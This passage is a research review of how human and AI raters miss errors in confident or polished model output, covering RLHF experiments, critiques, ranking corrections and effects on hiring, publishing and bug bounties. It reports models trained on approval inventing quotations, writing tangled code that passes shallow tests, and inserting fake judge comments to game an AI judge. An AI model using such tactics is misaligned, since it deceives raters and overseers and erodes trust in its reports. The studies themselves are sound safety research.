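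The imitators had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. After the training, Meta's model LLaMA used a list in 81% of the cases where ChatGPT did, up from 13%. The share of its answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. But on a test of short factual questions, the largest version's score fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitator both explained how one machine-learning method improves on another, using an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the imitator's answer was completely wrong while ChatGPT's was mostly correct.

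These results do not show how many errors the crowd workers missed, because the workers never saw the factual questions. Many of the requests they did see may have involved few facts, and the imitators had become much better at following instructions, which is a good reason to rate them highly. Workers also gave better ratings to imitators built on larger models, which were more accurate, so they did not judge by style alone. Gudibande and colleagues plausibly argue that a confident style easily fools people without expertise or much time, but they did not vary either expertise or time.

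### Confident errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured missed errors more directly. They asked five models to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in different tones, for example "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowd workers marked the errors in these answers, and the three researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves.

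| Tone | Answers that crowd workers marked as factually wrong | Answers that the researchers marked as factually wrong | Most that the crowd can have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column divides the first percentage by the second. It assumes that every answer the crowd marked really was wrong, so the true shares are probably lower.

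Crowd workers marked cautious answers as wrong three times as often as assertive ones, although the researchers found about half as many errors in the cautious answers as in the assertive ones. The researchers checked at most 60 answers in each tone, so the difference they found between the tones could be chance. The gap between the crowd's and the researchers' ratings of assertive answers is too large to be chance. However, the researchers expected a particular result, and they acknowledge that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased.

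Crowd workers were instructed to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. They had to look for seven kinds of error in both answers in that time, so they could look up a fact or two, but hardly every claim.

The totals are not enough to show that a confident tone makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Crowd workers may have taken hesitation as a sign of error and marked cautious answers more often, whether those answers were right or wrong, which would be a change of criterion. Calculating d′, the measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, would require knowing which answers they marked.

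Tone mattered more than vocabulary. Crowd workers marked 5.1% of answers in simple language as wrong and 4.4% of those in technical language, a difference small enough to be chance. Their general impression of an answer also affected how they rated its accuracy. When Hosking and colleagues showed them an answer to a different question, the workers rated it as less accurate, although they had been told to judge accuracy regardless of the question.

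Another group of workers rated the answers for overall quality and tended to give more assertive answers higher ratings (a correlation of 0.68). Developers who train models on such ratings may therefore reward a tone that hides errors.

Length can have a similar effect. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, paid 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. In one set of experiments, an answer came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), a short one, or only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, people gave the right one the higher estimate 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation,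 where guessing would give 50%. The data favour no real difference between the two figures.

Longer explanations therefore shifted the criterion but left d′ almost unchanged, close to zero. Most participants knew little about the subjects. When they rejected the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's had been right 39% of the time. Judging by their pay, they spent about a minute on each of these questions. The researchers had also chosen confident or hesitant wording regardless of whether the answer was right, so the wording could mislead people but not help them. With the models' usual explanations, people did slightly better (59% to 60%).

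### Postgraduates and programmers

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) compared 377 crowd workers with 20 people who had at least a master's degree. GPT-4 wrote twelve versions of the answers to 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and the researchers edited them. Some versions had factual errors, others had spelling or grammar mistakes, and each came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The crowd workers had to wait at least 20 seconds before choosing the better of two answers. The postgraduates took about two minutes per pair.

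Wu and Aji turned these choices into Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If one answer is rated D points above another, its expected score against it is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as a half. The table uses this formula to show how well the correct 100-word answer should do against versions with one flaw:

| Flaw in the other answer | Expected score with crowd workers | Expected score with postgraduates |
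|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% |
| Several minor factual errors | 58% | 69% |
| Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% |
| Grammatical mistakes | 61% | 58% |
| Half the length | 67% | 68% |

The major errors were easy to spot. One answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Crowd workers still penalised such errors less than brevity. Wu and Aji state in their summary that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were short or ungrammatical, but the postgraduates did so only when the answer had a single minor error.

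People may notice an error in an answer and still prefer that answer, perhaps because it is more helpful, so Wu and Aji asked about accuracy separately. Crowd workers rated short answers with major errors almost as accurate as short correct ones (955 against 963). So they had mostly missed the errors or had not read the answers carefully.

Wu and Aji call the postgraduates experts, but they chose questions that needed no special expertise. Programmers judging answers about programming are a better test of whether subject knowledge helps people catch errors. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues put 517 questions from a programmers' forum to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and found incorrect information in 52% of its answers. Twelve programmers then compared some of these answers with ones that people had written on the forum, and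 overlooked the incorrect information in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time.

The programmers generally preferred the human answers and rated them as more correct, but they chose ChatGPT's 35% of the time. Some said they preferred a wrong answer because it was comprehensive and well written. Despite their subject knowledge, the programmers missed 39% of the errors. It is unknown how much that knowledge helped, because no one without programming experience judged the same answers. Interpreting the 39% also requires knowing what share of correct answers the programmers wrongly suspected.

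The error rates in all these experiments are out of date, because GPT-3.5 and its contemporaries made mistakes that current models rarely make. Raters of current models probably face rarer and subtler errors. The nearest equivalent in these experiments is the single minor error in some of Wu and Aji's test answers, typically an invented name or a wrong number. It barely affected even the postgraduates' choices, though some of them may have noticed it and not minded.

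### Can a ranking correct for style?

Ratings like Wu and Aji's also determine the ranking on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Visitors to this public website put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. A model that writes long, neatly formatted answers could rise in the ranking without being more accurate, so the site's operators estimate the effect of style and remove it. They assume that the probability that model A beats model B in a vote is

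$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b+\gamma x)}}.$$

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, x is the difference between their answers in a countable feature, such as length or the number of headings, lists or bold phrases, and γ measures how much voters favour that feature. If there are several features, each has its own γ and x. Without the term γx, this is the Elo formula on a different scale.

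The operators can estimate γ because a model's style varies from one answer to the next. If A beats B more often when A's answer is longer than B's, the estimate of γ for length will be positive. Ranking the models by a and b alone shows roughly how they would do if all answers had the same length and formatting.

Wu and Aji's data include answers known to be wrong, so they can show what such a correction achieves. Crowd workers rated long answers with major errors at 1025 points and short correct ones at 970. Averaged over the six kinds of answer, the long version scored about 93 points more than the short one. Adding those 93 points to the short correct answer moves it ahead of the long wrong one, but its expected score against it is only 55%. The postgraduates' ratings give the short correct answer an expected score of 69% without any correction. Correcting for length can put the answers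 in the right order, but it cannot replace the fact-checking that the voters did not do.

The correction would also barely change the estimated strengths of Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models. Their answers resembled ChatGPT's in length and use of lists, so the style difference x would usually be small. The correction counts only words and formatting, so it would not adjust for a confident tone.

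Correcting for length can also take away credit that a model deserved. An answer may be longer because it explains something that the other one leaves out, and voters may prefer it for that explanation. The votes don't show whether voters liked the content or the length.

### Liking the prose

Specialists can enjoy a polished text without finding it much more trustworthy. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, ran a pilot study with 20 researchers who work on language technology. They had GPT-3.5 improve passages from papers published in 2022, mostly from the introductions, using instructions common among scientists, such as "Please polish the following text". Two participants read each of 200 pairs of original and improved passages and indicated which version they preferred in several respects.

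The researchers who rated the texts found the improved versions clearer (0.38 standard deviations from neutral) and more exciting (0.26). For trustworthiness, their preference was only 0.10, which could be chance (p = 0.054). Miletić and Falk defined a trustworthy text partly as one that presents its arguments clearly, so even this small preference may reflect clarity. Individual researchers also differed from the average, with some clearly trusting the originals more and others the improved versions.

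By contrast, readers with a machine-learning background in Akpinar and colleagues' experiment rated model-edited abstracts as the most trustworthy. Neither study included false claims, so we can't tell from them whether specialists would have missed an error in the improved text. Miletić and Falk's results do show that a vote for the better-written text is a poor substitute for judging its claims. What people say about machine prose may not match their ratings either. Five of the researchers were generally negative about it in interviews afterwards, although the ratings as a whole favoured the improved versions.

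### Expertise, time or sources?

Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers missed many factual errors, even though they had a search engine and instructions to use it. In answers with a normal tone, the three researchers found nearly five times as many factual errors as the workers did. The researchers had no special knowledge of many of the topics, such as how to make sloe gin, so their advantage probably came mainly from checking more carefully.

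Wu and Aji's postgraduates had more education and more time than the crowd. We can use the model of Dana's reading to estimate roughly how much of the difference in scores time alone could explain. In that model, d′ grows with the square root of the time spent when the surface of the text doesn't help. That condition roughly holds here, because the answers with major errors read much like the correct ones. If we treat people's choices as judgements of accuracy, the expected scores of 59% for the crowd and 83% for the postgraduates correspond to d′ values of about 0.34 and 1.33, respectively.

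The postgraduates would have needed about 15 times as long as the crowd to gain that much from time alone, but they took at most six times as long, since the crowd spent at least 20 seconds. If the square-root rule holds here, the postgraduates must also have learned more from each minute, because they knew more or read more attentively. The result would be the same if crowd workers clicked at random once the 20 seconds were up.

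The most useful kind of help also depends on the error. Even a sleep researcher might miss the mistake in the nap paragraph without opening the cited paper. A reader who opens it but knows nothing about research methods might see the word "survey" and not realise why it matters. To catch the mistake, she would need the source, some expertise, and the time to use both.

An experiment could separate the effects of expertise, time and access to sources. Doctors and lawyers would both check medical and legal texts, so each participant would be a specialist on half the texts and an educated outsider on the other half. Differences in diligence or general ability would then largely cancel out. The researchers would randomly assign each participant either two or twenty minutes per claim, and would also decide at random who may open the sources.

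A study of this question would also have to vary the wording while keeping the claims the same. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) describes a test that presents the same scientific ideas in different styles, but its judges are language models. For human readers, one set of texts should present valid claims in good prose and invalid ones in the clumsy prose of a careless writer. The other set should present all the claims in good prose. The drop in d′, a measure of how well readers tell valid claims from invalid ones, from the first set to the second would show how much they had relied on the writing.

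The model predicts a smaller drop in d′ for specialists than for outsiders. Suppose the writing alone gives everyone a d′ of 1, as it did Dana, and outsiders learn as much per minute as she does. With two minutes to judge, outsiders' d′ would fall from 1.18 to 0.63 if all the claims were in good prose. If specialists learn ten times as much per minute, theirs would fall from 2.24 to 2.00. If specialists lost as much as outsiders, that would suggest they too judge largely by the prose when they are in a hurry.

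Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a d′ difference of 0.3 between two groups with d′ around 1, researchers would need roughly 600 judgements of valid claims and 600 of invalid ones from each group, even if every judgement were independent. If each person judged 20 claims, that would take about 60 people per group, five times the number of programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study.

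## Does training on human approval make errors harder to find?

When developers train a model on people's ratings, it can earn a reward for errors that raters tend to miss. In a 2024 experiment, this training left the models' answers about as accurate as before, but people accepted many more of the wrong ones. Critics later found flaws in how the researchers had trained the models, and these flaws make it doubtful that ordinary training would have the same effect.

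### What approval rewards

Raters with a few minutes per answer approve most of the right answers and some of the wrong ones. In preference training, a reward model learns to predict these ratings, including the mistaken approvals, so whether an answer is right affects its score only to the extent that raters tend to notice.

Occasional slips by raters do little harm, because the reward model learns from thousands of ratings. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the ratings before the reward signal fell by half. Habits that raters share are a bigger problem, because they don't average out. If most raters believe answers that contain exact figures, the reward model will learn to score exact figures highly.

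A little algebra shows how much a model can gain from such habits. If p is the share of answers that are right, and raters approve a share H of the right answers and F of the wrong ones, then their overall approval is

$$A = pH + (1-p)F.$$

Suppose half the answers are right and raters approve 80% of those and 40% of the wrong ones, so that overall approval, A, is 60%. If the model gets 10 percentage points more of its answers right, approval rises by only 4 points. If it instead picks up a style that raises both approval rates by 10 points, approval rises by 10. The approval gained from greater accuracy is proportional to H − F, the gap between the two rates, so the worse raters are at telling right answers from wrong ones, the less the training rewards accuracy.

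Training on human approval won't necessarily favour style over accuracy, because the result also depends on which of the two the model can improve more easily. A model that has the facts in front of it may gain the most approval by using them, but one that has no way to find the answer can gain approval only by sounding more convincing.

### Three minutes per story, ten per program

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested with human participants whether training on human approval makes errors harder to find. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program. The program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average).

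The models were small, with about seven billion parameters. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, now LMArena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. This approximated their evaluators reasonably well, since evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

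Wen and colleagues used 250 questions for each task. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They could consult the text but had only three minutes per answer, and most people need about 15 minutes to read a text of that length (about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments). Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

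| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' mistakes, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, about 100 in each case. In the first row, evaluators ended up making more mistakes than they would have by guessing at random.

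Readers can also use these figures to tell whether evaluators became more trusting, like Ben, or worse at telling right from wrong, like Carla. Approving one more wrong answer adds a mistake, and approving one more right answer removes one. In the first row, approval rose by 6.0 points and mistakes by 15.6. If correctness stayed the same, approved wrong answers grew by 10.8 points, as a share of all answers, and approved right answers shrank by 4.8. For the Chatbot Arena reward, approved wrong answers grew by 8.4 points and approved right ones by 1.0. In programming, all of the extra approval went to wrong programs.

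So the evaluators became less able to tell right answers from wrong ones, and their d′ fell. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, by contrast, people followed more of Claude's advice, whether it was right or wrong, and their d′ hardly changed.

Evaluators made more mistakes after the model's training even though they put in at least as much effort. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after, and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs from after the training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The increase was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of evaluators making more mistakes after the training, depending on the task and reward. With only ten programmers, though, the programming result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

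Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were right. Correctness rose, and evaluators' false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flaws in the rewards made the errors convincing more than the extra training did.

### How the wrong answers changed

Before the training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. In one, it began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After the training, its arguments supported the chosen answer throughout, and their fallacies were subtler. Both versions of the model made up evidence, but the later version did so more convincingly. On a question about open-access journals, the earlier version argued in general terms that publishers would have more money to invest. The later version invented quotations from economic studies, with amounts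 in the billions, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

The training therefore removed contradictions, which a quick check would catch, but left invented quotations, which a reader can detect only by searching the text.

The programs became harder to read after the training. They had fewer helper functions, the small named units programmers use to divide up a task, and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program relied on their own tests instead, and wrong programs often passed all of those. One passed an evaluator's four tests but only 26.8% of the full set. Before the training, the model's program for the same problem had failed the evaluator's first test. The later programs also contained fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as code that would crash on unusual input.

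Training on approval therefore need not make text more fluent. In the reading task, wrong answers came to look more plausible. In the programming task, evaluators learned less from each minute of inspection, which corresponds to a smaller k in the model of Dana's reading. In both cases the language model got better at passing the checks people had time to make.

These errors were also hard to detect with software. Wen and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity as input. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but did little better than chance on the errors that came from training on approval.

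### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found problems in its code. They posted their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, in December 2025, and it later appeared in the ICLR 2026 blog track.

In the reading task, both reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument. Without the story, they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

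During training, the model saw only the beginning of the story because the code cut off the rest. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the shortened texts, and it found that they lacked enough information to settle 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model ended up choosing the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

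The model could hardly raise p in the formula, and the reward model had little basis for telling right answers from wrong ones, so almost the only way left for the model to score higher was to argue more convincingly.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, giving the full story to both the model and the reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had slipped from about 52% to 50%. (An appendix to the critique puts the rise at 36% to 70%.)

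They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but one of their own tests does not fit this explanation. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected without the text, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the new instructions must therefore have stopped the decline. This version might still have misled evaluators, because the reward rose while accuracy stayed flat, much as Wen and colleagues had found that people approved more answers although no more of them were right.

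Chandna and colleagues showed that accuracy can rise a great deal when the model has the text, but they ran no human study, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers become easier or harder to spot. They also retested only one of the three combinations of task and reward, partly because each run occupied eight expensive processors for about three days.

Accuracy can rise while errors become harder to find. Suppose accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment. Accepted wrong answers would then fall from 24% to 20% of all answers. People would believe fewer false answers overall, but they would catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

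### A flaw or a design choice?

Chandna and colleagues include a reply from the original researchers, who say they limited the reward model's information by design. They argue that people with little time can't check every answer against a long article, so a reward model without the article imitates the supervision such people would give. Earlier experiments with the same texts had also withheld them from the judges. The researchers add that popular training software often truncates long texts, and that they never instructed a model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

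The reply is partly right, because many raters judge answers without opening the source. However, the original paper does not mention that the reward models lacked the story. The judges in the earlier experiments also had other help, such as a tool that marked which quotations came from the text. Without such a tool, an invented quotation could score as high as a real one. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the story, so the reward models had less information than the people they stood in for. *ContextRL* (2026) suggests that this difference matters, since its reward models caught more wrong answers when they had more reference information.

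Keeping most of the story from the model in training is harder to justify. A developer who wants correct answers would try not to ask questions the model can't answer. Truncation rarely leaves almost nine in ten questions unanswerable, though it may be common.

Even if the training was faulty, evaluators who had the text and a reason to be careful accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. But the critique does undermine the claim that standard training produces such answers, at least for the reading task.

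The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But Chandna and colleagues write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. They measured the starting model's accuracy at 35%. If accuracy stayed the same after training, Wen and colleagues' figures imply that the programmers' ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones (d′) fell from about 0.9 to 0.3. But the reward was a pair of simple tests, so the result shows the danger of training against a shallow check and is weaker evidence about training on human ratings.

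Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products whose developers trained models on user feedback, which they distinguish from paid annotators' ratings.

### Evidence from newer models

An experiment at Google DeepMind avoids the problem of the missing text. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions and supplied the reward. Both models saw the whole problem. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, not in training.

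Accuracy rose at first, to about 73%, and then fell while the reward kept rising. A model trained on the correct answers reached about 77%. The researchers never changed the judge, but it became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Its written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, so the new solutions somehow led it to check less.

Kenton and colleagues found that the trained model used authoritative language, declared some problems flawed and inserted comments written as if by the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained such comments. A person would probably notice them, so the experiment is good evidence that training against an imperfect judge can make the judge less accurate, but weak evidence about what would fool people. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a related weakness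 in AI judges. When given an argument for only one side, most of them erred mainly by accepting wrong answers, and training would reward those answers.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after preference training, more than 80% of answers got the top rating for satisfaction, a 48% increase. But the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). Unverified claims can still be true, so these results do not show how many more errors a reader would have accepted.

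A more recent study with human readers found almost no effect of preference training, although it measured persuasion and not whether people noticed errors. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political questions, such as whether Washington, DC should become a state. The texts came from different versions of a small Llama model, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source. Training the Llama model to imitate persuasive arguments made its texts shift opinions by 0.30 standard deviations more. Further preference training, on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments, added only 0.03.

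That result is less reassuring than it looks. With about 175 people in each group, the study could easily have missed an effect of 0.2. Dalmiere and colleagues took the pairs from the same collection of arguments that the model had already learned to imitate, so there may have been little left to learn. They also trained the model on a fixed set of arguments, whereas Wen and colleagues' models wrote new answers throughout the training and got a score for each, which gives a model more chance to learn which mistakes people will accept.

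## Has good writing stopped being a sign of good work?

Editors, employers and software maintainers receive too many submissions to inspect each one thoroughly. Researchers have measured how well the writing still indicates quality in the first two settings. Scientific papers with elaborate prose used to be more likely to be published, but among papers with signs of machine writing, the more elaborate ones are less likely to be. Employers on a freelance marketplace came to value a well-tailored application about 40% less. Software reviewers are busier too, but mainly because they receive more work. One project was under the most pressure after the reports it received had improved.

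### Complicated prose in preprints

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from three archives that together cover mathematics, the natural and social sciences, and law.

To find papers written with a model's help, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023. They compared how often each word appeared in the originals and the rewrites, then flagged later abstracts whose wording resembled the rewrites.

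They measured the complexity of the writing with the Flesch reading-ease score, turned upside down so that harder text scores higher:

$$\text{complexity} = 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 206.8$$

"Short afternoon naps improve memory in older adults" scores about −40. "Brief diurnal sleep episodes enhance mnemonic performance in elderly populations" makes the same claim and scores about 6. A high score therefore means that the prose sounds scholarly and is harder to read. Sounding scholarly is a surface cue, but a different one from the ease of reading that psychologists study.

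Kusumegi and colleagues used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for quality, and looked only at preprints posted since 2023. In all three archives, the writing in papers flagged for signs of machine help was more complex on average. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among unflagged papers but a lower chance among flagged ones.

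The researchers found the same reversal when they counted only syllables per word and when they measured promotional language. They also found it in 7,243 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2024, where they used referees' scores in place of publication.

### What could reverse the link?

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-written language often disguises weak research, but their detector may have produced part of this pattern. They acknowledge that it almost certainly misses authors who edit the model's text heavily. The flagged papers therefore come disproportionately from authors who changed little of it, and the most complex of these papers may be the least edited. Someone who doesn't revise a chatbot's abstract may also be careless with data. If so, complexity would still correlate with weak research, but as a sign of how little the author had revised.

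Publication is also an imperfect measure of merit, because referees see the prose too. They may have favoured learned-sounding papers in the past, which would produce the old link even if those papers were no better. If they now recognise and dislike a chatbot's style, the most complex machine-assisted papers would do worst whatever their content. The conference scores have the same problem, since those referees also read the prose. We would need another measure, such as whether the results replicate, to judge the research separately from the writing.

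A preprint from January 2023 had 17 months to reach a journal before the study ended, while one from May 2024 had only one month. Kusumegi and colleagues allowed for this by controlling for each preprint's month and field. The conference reviewed all its submissions in the same round, so the reversal there can't be due to some papers having had less time.

An editor who only wants to sort papers may not care why the link between complex writing and publication reversed, but she would need to know which papers a model had helped to write. If she couldn't tell, she would have to judge all the papers by the same cue. Assuming the two opposite links were equally strong and both groups had the same average publication rate, they would cancel out only when about half of the papers were machine-assisted. With a smaller share, complex writing would still point weakly towards publication. So a reversal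 among flagged papers does not mean that the cue has reversed for the editor.

The number of papers to assess is also growing. After their first flagged paper, authors posted between 36% and 60% more preprints than similar authors who had none, depending on the archive. The model may not account for all of this increase, because authors in a busy period have more chances to get a paper flagged. The data also end in mid-2024, so they only cover models much weaker than today's.

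### Letters written in a minute and a half

On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs, and workers apply with a price and a brief letter. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examined 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Before ChatGPT appeared, workers applied an average of 88 seconds after opening a job post.

Even this small effort could be informative. Many applicants pasted in a standard letter, so a letter that addressed the details of the job showed that the worker had read the post. Galdin and Silbert used a Meta model to score each letter from 0 to 18, mostly on how well the applicant had tailored it to the job. They found that the same worker wrote better-tailored letters when she spent longer on them. Workers who spent longer were also more likely, if hired, to finish the job with a five-star rating.

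To express what a letter was worth to employers, the researchers asked how far an applicant would have to cut her price to improve her chances as much as a better letter would. For a letter one standard deviation (SD) better, the answer is

$$\text{value} = \text{SD}\times\frac{\beta_{\text{letter}}}{|\beta_{\text{price}}|},$$

where the two β values show how strongly employers respond to one more point on the letter scale and to one more dollar of price. The table covers only applications that employers probably looked at, judging by their clicks:

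| What the employer would pay for | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A letter one standard deviation better | $26 | $15 |
| A letter one point better | about $9 | about $3 |
| A reputation score one standard deviation higher | $28 | $46 |

The value of a better letter fell by 42% per standard deviation but by 64% per point. The figures differ because letter scores varied more in the later period, presumably because only some workers used a model, so a standard deviation covered more points. The 64% figure is the relevant one for an applicant deciding whether to improve her letter by a given number of points.

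Employers had good reason to pay less. In the later period, a better-tailored letter no longer predicted that a hired worker would complete the job successfully. The link between time and tailoring reversed for letters written with the platform's own AI tool, introduced in April 2023, and workers who spent longer submitted less tailored letters. Judging by the completion data, even $15 may have been too much. But those data cover only workers who were hired. Employers may have hired people with poor letters only if those people had other strengths, which would hide part of any remaining link between tailoring and success.

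### Who gets hired?

Galdin and Silbert also estimated how hiring would change if employers could learn nothing from letters. They used data from before ChatGPT to build a model of the market in which more able workers find it easier to write a tailored letter, and then removed the letters. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth in ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

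Able workers lose because they tend to ask for more money. Without letters, employers choose more by price, and average wages fall by 5%. Employers gain less than 1%, because the lower wages make up for the weaker workers. Most of the harm therefore falls on the people whose good letters used to get them work.

These figures are simulated, and the real change was probably smaller, because employers in 2024 still gave letters some weight. The researchers also estimated "ability" from workers' effort and prices instead of measuring it with a test. If workers are willing to write careful letters for another reason, such as having few other offers, the estimate may reflect that instead of ability.

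Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform, but in the months just before and after it introduced its AI writing tool. Their data covered 5.8 million applications for jobs in web programming and internet marketing. They measured tailoring by how closely the important words in a letter matched those in the job post, which is cruder than Galdin and Silbert's score but doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

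Using the tool raised a letter's tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations. Workers who had written generic letters gained most from access, so good and bad applicants became harder to tell apart. The link between tailoring and callbacks (the employer contacting the worker) fell by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. Employers could not see who had used the tool, but experienced employers still adjusted more than newcomers (a fall of 51% against 29%).

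The link between tailoring and callbacks also weakened for workers who wrote without the tool, by 36% compared with 70% for letters written with it. Cui and colleagues interpret this as employers discounting everyone's letters. But some of these workers may have used ChatGPT instead, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool appeared. The 36% may therefore overstate how much employers discounted letters that people wrote themselves.

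Even before the tool was introduced, the tailoring of cover letters explained only about 0.03% of the variation in who got a callback. The figure is so small partly because callbacks are rare, and any single trait explains little of the variation in a rare event. It is still a reason to doubt that employers once chose people mainly by their letters.

Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the overall number of callbacks, hires or completed jobs. This is consistent with the simulated effects on who gets hired, because the same number of jobs can go to different people. But their data end five months after the tool arrived, and they did not estimate workers' ability, so nobody has yet observed whether employers hire weaker workers.

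### The end of curl's bug bounty

Curl is a free program for transferring data, and its code runs in most phones, cars and televisions. From 2019 the project paid people who reported security vulnerabilities, and by mid-2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine ones. But curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg (2025), complained in *Death by a thousand slops* that the system was breaking down. He reported that only about 5% of that year's submissions had been genuine vulnerabilities, and about 20% were "AI slop", machine-written reports of problems that did not exist.

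The curl project was receiving about two reports a week. Three or four members of its seven-person security team worked on each report, spending between half an hour and three hours apiece. Some of them had only three hours a week for curl.

The obvious slop can't account for most of the wasted time. Even if the team had thrown out every report it recognised as slop, only about 6% of the rest would have been genuine, compared with roughly 15% in 2024. Stenberg suspected that many of the other bad reports were also machine-written, but he could not tell. If he was right, those reports were better imitations, because they looked like the work of a mistaken person.

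Some machine-found problems were real even then. Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025* that the team had worked through 809 possible problems from two AI tools and confirmed and fixed about 15%. Many of these were probably ordinary bugs, so the figure isn't comparable with the 5%. But the people who ran those tools were working with the project, whereas many of the bounty hunters apparently passed on whatever a chatbot produced.

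The curl team tried to discourage careless reporters. According to LWN, a free software news site, the team asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. The team banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reports that when Stenberg announced in January 2026 that the bounty would end, the project had already received 20 submissions that year, seven of them within sixteen hours. The payments stopped at the end of the month.

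Reports then became better and more frequent. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote in April that slop was no longer a problem and that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back at 15% to 16%. Almost every report now showed signs of AI in its wording, including the good ones, so a machine-like style was no longer much use as a warning.

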